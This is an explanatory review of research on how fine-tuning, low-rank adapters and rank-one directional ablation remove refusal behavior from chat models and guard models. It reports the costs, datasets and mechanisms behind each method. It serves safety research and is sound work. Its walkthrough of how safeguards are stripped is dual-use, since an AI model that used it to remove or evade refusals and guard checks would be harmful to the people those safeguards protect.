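# Why small low-rank weight updates suffice to remove safety behavior

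## How refusals are trained and what a low-rank adapter changes

Chat models such as ChatGPT refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. They learn to refuse late in training, and the behavior is fragile. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) disabled it in open chat models with a very simple edit, and the edited models kept most of their other abilities. Refusals can also weaken by accident. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that further training on harmless data can be enough, even when it changes only a small add-on to the model. Whether an ordinary small update will remove refusals is a separate question from whether one can.

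Researchers have looked for the weakness in a single direction of the model's internal activity, a small share of its weights, the first few words of its answers, and a sensitive path from recognizing harm to refusing.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. For the larger model, pretraining took about 47 days on a large cluster, and everything after it took about nine.

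Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. When given an instruction, it treats the instruction as a passage to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this with a small open model. A base model also reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the chat model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that trains the chat model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model.

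Safety training applies the same methods to different examples. In the supervised stage, developers mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the ordinary examples, and train the model in the same way on both, making the target answer more probable token by token. Few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The proportions were similar for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, where safety sets supplied 86,224 of 2,253,916 supervised prompts (3.8%) and 11,881 of 200,000 preference-training prompts (5.9%). A behavior that takes few examples to teach may also be easy to remove, but these proportions alone do not show that.

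Some companies also train refusals during reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to reward a model for correctly choosing between full compliance and outright refusal. The model's choice depended heavily on how the request was worded. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same figures when the wording sounded more suspicious.

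Training on refusal examples makes the model more likely to answer certain kinds of requests with "I can't help with that", but it doesn't require the model to forget anything it learned in pretraining. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), called the change that fine-tuning typically makes a "wrapper" on top of the underlying capabilities. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pretraining leaves the model with internal representations of harmful content, and safety training routes them to refusal instead of compliance.

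Models that lack the knowledge in question provide decent evidence for this picture. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text on biology with possible weapons uses. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, over 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge, their test subject, during pretraining. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than twenty times as much retraining text as a model with only filtered data to catch up with an unfiltered one. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation also describes removing harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open models.

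Filtering training data doesn't prevent all misuse. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Writing a fake product review or a defamatory article takes no rare knowledge, only the ability to write, which no developer would want to filter out. Developers therefore have to rely on the model to refuse requests like these.

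### Weights, activations and directions

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. As the model processes a prompt, it produces a list for each token position at every layer. These lists are called activations. Each is often several thousand numbers long and represents the token and what the model has computed so far from its context.

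In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each layer adds to this list. It does not write a fresh one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the step for one layer, which contains an attention module (it moves information between token positions) and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (it transforms each position separately). Leaving out some rescaling, and writing *h* for the activations that enter the layer:

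```
after attention:   h′ = h + Attn(h)
after the MLP:     h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the tokens' initial representation and everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Later layers can therefore use what an early layer adds, unless another layer cancels it first.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so we can measure how far it extends along any direction in that space. In two dimensions, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the activation extends two units along the direction. Subtracting 2 times the direction from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along that direction. Removing a component this way is a type of projection.

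Saying that a model represents a concept as a direction means that the component of its activations along that direction is large when the concept is present and small when it is absent, and that changing the component changes the model's behavior to match. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal, along which activations on harmful and harmless requests differ on average. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers who find a direction for any concept may have missed other structures that affect the same behavior, so a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusal need not be its only representation of refusal.

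### Rank and the arithmetic of LoRA

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act. Here is a matrix of rank one:

```
[ 2  4  6 ]     [ 2 ]
[ 1  2  3 ]  =  [ 1 ]  ×  [ 1  2  3 ]
[ 3  6  9 ]     [ 3 ]
```

The matrix has nine entries, but it is the product of a column and a row, so six numbers determine them all. For any input (*x*, *y*, *z*), the output is (2, 1, 3) multiplied by a number that depends only on the sum *x* + 2*y* + 3*z*. The matrix therefore responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction. Adding a second column-times-row product, in which neither the column nor the row is a multiple of the original, would give a matrix of rank two. A three-by-three matrix can have rank three at most, and the weight matrices of neural networks typically have the full rank that their size allows.

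Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, used this to make fine-tuning cheap. They guessed that the change a model needs in order to take on a new task has a low rank even though the weights themselves do not. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains an addition to it:

```
W′ = W + BA
```

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W* but a rank of at most *r*. For an input *x*, the adapted layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. *B* is set to zero before training, so the adapted model begins identical to the original, and training changes only *A* and *B*. On GPT-3, whose weight matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two could suffice.

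A rank-*r* adapter for a *d* × *k* matrix contains *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size, contains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it contains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many, and a rank-1 adapter contains 8,192, or 0.05%.

These percentages count the numbers that training can set, and they don't limit the size of the effect. Even a rank-1 adapter can change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, by any amount. A low rank limits the number of independent directions the adapter can use. The effect of a rank-8 adapter depends on only eight directions of its input, and it can change the output along only eight directions. The total across a model is larger, because each of its many matrices can have its own adapter. Eight directions per matrix is more than enough if refusing depends on a handful, but if it depended on hundreds of independent directions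 in every matrix, the adapter could not reach most of them. Even when an adapter has the capacity to remove refusals, the data and the training determine which directions it uses.

Small adapters also take little storage. In the GPT-3 example of Hu and colleagues, an adapter takes about 35 megabytes and a full copy of the model takes 350 gigabytes, so storing the model with a hundred adapters takes 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. An operator can add *BA* into *W* so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract it and load another adapter.

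Low-rank adaptation makes it practical to give each user a personal adapter, which a service trains on, or generates from, that user's data and loads only for them. If a small update can remove refusals, then each personal adapter creates a slightly different model that may no longer refuse, and a safety test of the shared base model does not cover it.

### How researchers measure the loss of refusals

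The usual test is simple in outline. Researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model before and after the change, and compute

```
harmful compliance rate = requests answered harmfully / all harmful requests
```

Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. Deciding which answers to count in the numerator is the hard part.

The quickest way to measure refusals is keyword matching, in which a program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues used such a count as a refusal score. Because it doesn't show whether an answer makes sense or contains anything dangerous, they also used a separate safety score, for which a judge model (a language model trained to classify text) labeled each answer as harmful or not.

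The absence of an apology is therefore weak evidence that an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and pointed out that it was false. Keyword matching scores this as a successful attack. Newer training methods make the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer some risky questions with general, non-operational guidance, which may contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. Keyword matching can also miss a successful attack, when a model apologizes and then supplies what the user wanted.

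Written rules help the judge with such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance, along with a fictional story that contains the harmful specifics. An answer that stays on topic but contains nothing usable counts as a refusal.

Judges still disagree about how often an attack succeeds. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators over the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an attack on the prompt, and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labeled the answers by hand and found 48 harmful ones. Keyword matching caught 41 of these but also flagged 27 harmless answers, so about two in five of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged dozens of refusals as harmful, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depends on the threshold for counting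 an answer as harmful. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

The choice of evaluator doesn't change the conclusion when effects are large. When Wan and colleagues compared the prompt attack with removal of the refusal direction, every evaluator scored the removal at least 58 percentage points higher. Differences of a few points do depend on the evaluator, and studies of ordinary fine-tuning often report differences of that size.

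Harmfulness scores can also be misleading for fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, when they trained low-rank adapters on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-8B's measured harmfulness rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the researchers read replies from the Qwen models trained on such short-answer tasks, they found that many were incoherent, some only a single letter long, and that the judge model had marked many such replies as unsafe. The models had partly lost the ability to answer in sentences, which is a different problem from being willing to help with crimes.

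The same experiments show that measured changes in safety depend heavily on the test questions and the model's starting point. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The models also differed widely before any fine-tuning, when the judge rated 5.1% of the Llama model's answers harmful, against 27.0% for Qwen-3-4B. A rate of 10% after fine-tuning would therefore mean a loss of safety in the Llama model and a large gain in the Qwen model.

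## How little fine-tuning removes refusals

### Ten harmful examples

By late 2023, developers could download the weights of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and pay OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affected these models' refusals. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

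Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five weight updates, and training on fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalized from a few harmful examples to many other kinds of requests.

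Qi and colleagues changed all of the Llama model's weights in these tests. In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that low-rank adapters were enough to remove refusals, even on a model ten times as large. The fine-tuning used one GPU and cost less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the adapted model refused 5 (0.6%). The adapted model also stopped refusing most requests to infringe copyright, a category missing from the fine-tuning data.

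The adapted model did no worse on two tests of general ability. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about how a situation will continue.

An attack can work without harmful training data. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but were meant to weaken refusals, and fine-tuning on them took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless examples built for the same purpose substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed GPT and Gemini models. Because all of these updates were designed to weaken refusals, they provide little evidence about what happens when a customer fine-tunes a model only to improve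 it at some task.

### Harmless examples

To imitate that customer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly did somewhat less damage. These increases are serious, but much smaller than those from ten harmful examples.

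In every test of fine-tuning on benign data, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspect that safety training had covered those subjects less thoroughly.

In the same experiments, a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each training step, generally did more damage. *DataRx* (2026) uses this to dispute an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Studies that found little damage may have used low learning rates and models that were unusually safe to begin with. Higher rates also improved accuracy on most of the tasks in *DataRx*, so ordinary developers have good reason to use them.

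*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports the largest safety losses from harmless data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples, starting from each model as released and from two versions with extra safety training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, the set of requests that Qi and colleagues built, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The MMLU scores below are for the Alpaca runs.

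| Starting model | Harmful compliance before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
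| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Ten thousand extra safety examples did not prevent the loss in either model. Direct preference optimization, a different kind of safety training, did not prevent it either. A Llama model trained with it also went from 0% to 67.0%.

The 100 examples here did more damage than a whole dataset did in 2023, but Guo and colleagues went over them several times, at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues had used for Llama 2. The number of examples is a poor measure of how heavily a model was trained. These figures also come from changing all the weights, and low-rank adapters trained on the same 100 examples did far less damage.

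Fine-tuning reduced the models' science ability much less than their refusals. To make the comparison fair, Guo and colleagues first trained copies of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, so that both the science skill and the refusals were recent additions. Training on the same 100 Alpaca examples then lowered Qwen's SciQ accuracy from 96.1% to 91.4% and Llama's from 90.9% to 77.4%. They describe the loss as about 10%.

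The MMLU results are less reassuring, since Llama lost 14 to 16 points and Qwen lost 3 to 5. Random guessing scores about 25 points, so the released Llama model lost nearly a third of its original margin above chance. Its refusals were certainly more fragile than its knowledge, but it lost some knowledge too.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the examples are chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of refusals. They used two published methods to score Alpaca examples by how much training on them would push the weights against what safety training taught, then trained Llama on the 100 that scored lowest. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7% to 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. They also report that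 the most conflicting examples do comparable damage, but give figures only for the random and lowest-scoring sets.

Refusals can therefore fail without strong conflict. Strong conflict does seem to increase the damage, which was 9 to 29 percentage points lower with the low-conflict set in five of the six comparisons.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that the choice of harmless fine-tuning examples strongly affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. They ranked the examples by a new estimate of risk and trained rank-8 adapters on sets of 1,000. With examples from the Dolly dataset, the riskiest set gave Qwen3-8B a harmful compliance rate of 71.3%, and the safest gave 2.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 79.8% and 4.7%. A ranking made with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked on larger versions. At 32 billion parameters,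 the riskiest set gave 28.9% and the safest 2.0%.

The two papers may disagree less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues also tried the two older scoring approaches that Guo and colleagues relied on, and found both unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, the same model and data, one approach gave 33.1% for its riskiest set and 26.7% for its safest. So a supposedly low-conflict set could still contain many damaging examples. The two groups also used different tests and judges, and one trained all the weights while the other trained adapters, so the question isn't settled.

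The middle of the ranking is a better guide to what most users might see, since most would not upload the riskiest thousand examples in a collection. After training on Dolly examples from the middle of the ranking, the rate was 10.2% for Qwen and 37.5% for Llama.

### Several adapters in a row

A service that personalizes a model would probably keep training it as the user's data grew. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) simulated this with models of about a billion parameters. It measured accuracy and shifts in the models' predictions, but not refusals.

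Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured safety after training three rank-16 adapters in succession, on code, German summaries and science questions, and merging each into the model before training the next. This was not one person's data, but it is the nearest available substitute. They tried all six orders and tested each result on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On average, harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. It rose less for Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

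Llama finished between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order of the tasks. It was at 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but ended at 47.7% on average when they came last.

Some of that increase may be measurement error, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges mistake short, broken answers for harmful ones after this kind of training. But measurement error can't explain all of it, because three rounds of training on code alone raised Llama's rate by 22.9 points.

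After fine-tuning, Llama also became less likely to refuse in general. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. Many users would welcome that change, and a developer who looked only at user complaints might think the new model was an improvement.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one group of settings, because they are expensive. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether longer training makes the damage worse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one of their task orders with three random seeds, and the final rates for Llama and Mistral varied by only a few points, so chance probably doesn't explain the main result.

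Model size does not explain it either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), fine-tuning meant to protect models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests) made them less safe. The decline was largest in the smallest model, which has two billion parameters, but models with 12 to 14 billion also became less safe.

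### Guard models

Some services add a guard model, a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and stop them before they reach the main model. Developers may fine-tune the guard too, for example to suit a hospital or a law firm. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples.

The refusal rate of Granite Guardian, a guard model, fell from 85% to 0%, but all of its outputs became ambiguous, matching neither the keywords for refusal nor those for compliance. Hossain and colleagues describe these outputs as incoherent. The model no longer works as a guard, but it seems more broken overall than stripped of only its refusals.

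WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%. The test had only 20 requests, so these changes were from seven refusals to one and from one to three. Keyword matching also works poorly on guard models. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs were ambiguous.

In a better test of WildGuard, which used four sets of harmful requests and a separate judge model, harmful compliance rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are especially brittle because they represent harm along fewer directions than chat models do. But three models are too few to establish this, and one of them refused more often after fine-tuning.

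### Four facts to explain

The first fact is the small size of the change. A low-rank adapter can remove almost all of a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals quickly, though not always at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved toward those of a model trained on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score fell below 1. Refusals seem to persist until the weights have changed by a certain amount, then fail. They can return just as quickly. Ten safety examples brought the models that Guo and colleagues had trained on 100 harmless examples back to 0%.

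Other abilities survive fine-tuning much better than refusals do. The best evidence is that exam scores did not change in the models Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned. Guo and colleagues' Llama models did lose some of their other abilities, which suggests that the difference is one of degree and that refusals are not wholly separate from everything else the model does.

Damage from harmless data is the hardest of the four to explain, because nothing in Alpaca or Dolly teaches a model to answer harmful requests. It is also the least consistent, since one set of a thousand harmless examples can ruin a model's refusals while another from the same collection barely affects them. An explanation has to account for that difference.

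## The view that refusal passes through one direction

A low-rank adapter can remove a behavior that depends on only a few directions, and refusal seems to be such a behavior. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a single refusal direction in each model. Erasing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

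### Finding a direction by subtraction

The method is called difference of means. Researchers run a set of harmful requests through the model, record the activation at the same point each time, and average the results. They do the same with harmless requests and subtract:

```
r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)
```

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (4, 7), which average to (4, 6), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful activation extends 7.2 units along this direction, and the average harmless one extends 2.2.

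Averaging cancels much of what varies within each group, such as length and phrasing, and keeps whatever differs between the groups. That may include things unrelated to refusing, such as harmful requests mentioning weapons and crime more often than requests for recipes do. Almost any two sets of prompts would have different means, so the subtraction by itself shows only a correlation.

### Erasing the direction and adding it

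To test whether the direction affects behavior, Arditi and colleagues first subtracted each activation's component along that direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests, a method called directional ablation. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a judge model labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

This result alone would be weak evidence, because interfering with a model's activations can break it, and a broken model doesn't refuse either. The researchers also tested the opposite by adding the direction during 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous. General damage would be unlikely to produce a fluent refusal with an invented reason.

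The adding test is also insufficient alone, because a direction might trigger refusals when added yet play no part in ordinary ones. The erasing test addresses this by checking whether the models still refuse without the direction. Together, the tests show that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal under the conditions tested.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added random directions to the activations instead of refusal directions, to test whether any strong push causes refusals. It found that the increase in refusals was specific to the refusal directions.

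Attacks on the prompt provide more evidence. An automated search can find a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such string on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests. The string reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left the alignment high. The search aimed to elicit harmful answers and did not target the direction, so this suppression suggests that the direction matters beyond the researchers' own interventions. However, they tested only one string and one small model.

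After the direction was erased, Llama-3-8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat that sentence, so erasure doesn't work simply by preventing a model from producing the words of a refusal.

### Why erasing a direction is a rank-one change

Directional ablation changes the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that permanently changing the weights has exactly the same effect, and the change to each matrix has rank one. A two-by-two example shows why.

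Take the direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix *W* with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). For the input (1, 1), *W* produces (4, 6), which extends 7.2 units along *r*. The change has to remove the component along *r* for every input, so we need to know how that component depends on the input. Multiplying the top row by 0.6 and the bottom row by 0.8, then adding, gives (5, 2.2). For any input (*x*, *y*), the output therefore extends 5*x* + 2.2*y* units along *r*, and the part to remove is *r* multiplied by that number. As a matrix, this is a column times a row:

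```
[ 0.6 ]                    [ 3  1.32 ]
[ 0.8 ]  ×  [ 5  2.2 ]  =  [ 4  1.76 ]
```

This product has rank one, and subtracting it from *W* leaves:

```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 3  1.32 ]     [ 0  −0.32 ]
[ 4  2 ]  −  [ 4  1.76 ]  =  [ 0   0.24 ]
```

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (−0.32, 0.24). This output's component along *r* is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0, and the component is also 0 for every other input.

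A low-rank adapter makes exactly this change if *B* is the column (−0.6, −0.8) and *A* is the row (5, 2.2). The part to remove is always one column times one row, whatever the matrix's size. A rank-1 adapter can therefore make the change, and a rank-8 adapter can change seven more directions as well.

Erasing one of the two directions in the toy case removes half of what the matrix can express. Erasing one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095, which is one reason to expect that a model could stop refusing and keep nearly all of its other behavior.

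Training may not find the edit even if an adapter has the capacity for it. An ordinary adapter also attaches to only some of a model's matrices, so it may be unable to reproduce the edit exactly.

### What the edited models kept

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on the models before and after the edit. The table gives scores for the largest model in each family on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

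| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | 73.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

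Most of the changes on MMLU and GSM8K are too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B is the clearest exception among the 13 models, as its GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models learn to handle cautiously. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B rejected the premise, while the edited model offered possible motives for the supposed cover-up. So the edit affected some related behavior as well as outright refusals, though it was far more selective than Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama on 100 harmless examples.

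### System prompts and newer models

Results from Llama 2 fit the single-direction view least well. The model's default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation, prohibits harmful, unethical or illegal content. With that prompt, the edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Without it, the model complied with 79.9%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it.

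The edited models could no longer represent the direction, yet system prompts still kept them from answering most of the requests. Llama 2 must therefore have some other way to avoid giving harmful answers, at least when the prompt tells it to. Qwen 7B showed no such effect. It answered 79.2% of the requests under its own short default prompt and 75.5% under Llama 2's, so the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may be more responsive to system prompts.

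All 13 models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold for larger, proprietary or future systems. None was a modern reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such chains of thought disrupt simple attempts to steer refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that models can refuse along several directions, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that training can keep several active at once.

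### What the direction represents

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger, which the model responds to by refusing.

Base models give some support to that reading. The researchers took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in their base models. Although base models don't refuse, their activations also aligned with the direction on harmful requests and not on harmless ones. Safety training had apparently connected an existing representation to refusal. If so, further training could break the connection without changing the representation.

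Other observations suggest that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss. *HARC* (2026) found that the agreement depends on depth, with the two directions diverging most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

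A small test by Arditi and colleagues fits this separation. They gave the edited Llama-3-8B a list of requests and asked which it should reject. It picked the same ones as the original model, including a request for Molotov cocktail instructions, although its reasons made little sense. It could still sort the requests but no longer acted on the result. This was a single exchange, so it is weak evidence.

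### Whether fine-tuning takes the same route

Besides deliberately editing their models, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful examples with a low-rank adapter. The fine-tuned model used refusal phrases in 0% of its answers, compared with 1% for the edited model, and 8% of its answers were labeled safe, compared with 15%. This comparison doesn't show that the adapter had erased the refusal direction, because two models can behave alike for different internal reasons. To test that, researchers have to measure the direction before and after fine-tuning.

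In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat adds along the refusal direction when the model reads harmful requests. In a version that others had fine-tuned on medical text, the layer added roughly a quarter less than in the original.

They then separated the effect of the layer's own weights from the effect of its inputs. Almost none of the loss came from the weights; the earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal. Fine-tuning had therefore not made anything like the rank-one edit at that layer, and the measurement does not show what had changed in the earlier layers.

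Despite the weaker signal, the medical model still refused all 100 harmful requests in a plain test. It failed mainly in harder tests, complying with 31% of requests when an attacker added a specially optimized string and with 28.8% of harmful medical requests. This fits the earlier observation that refusals hold until a model has changed by a certain amount and then fail.

Chhabra and colleagues restored some refusals by slightly amplifying what a weight matrix already writes along the original model's refusal direction, mostly on inputs that resemble harmful requests. This repair is the toy edit with its sign reversed. In a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, it cut compliance with harmful financial requests from 71.8% to 7.0%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. In a finance version of Llama 2, compliance fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

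Adding the direction makes undamaged models refuse more too, so the repair would probably work to some extent whatever had caused the loss of refusal. Its success therefore doesn't show that the missing signal was the cause.

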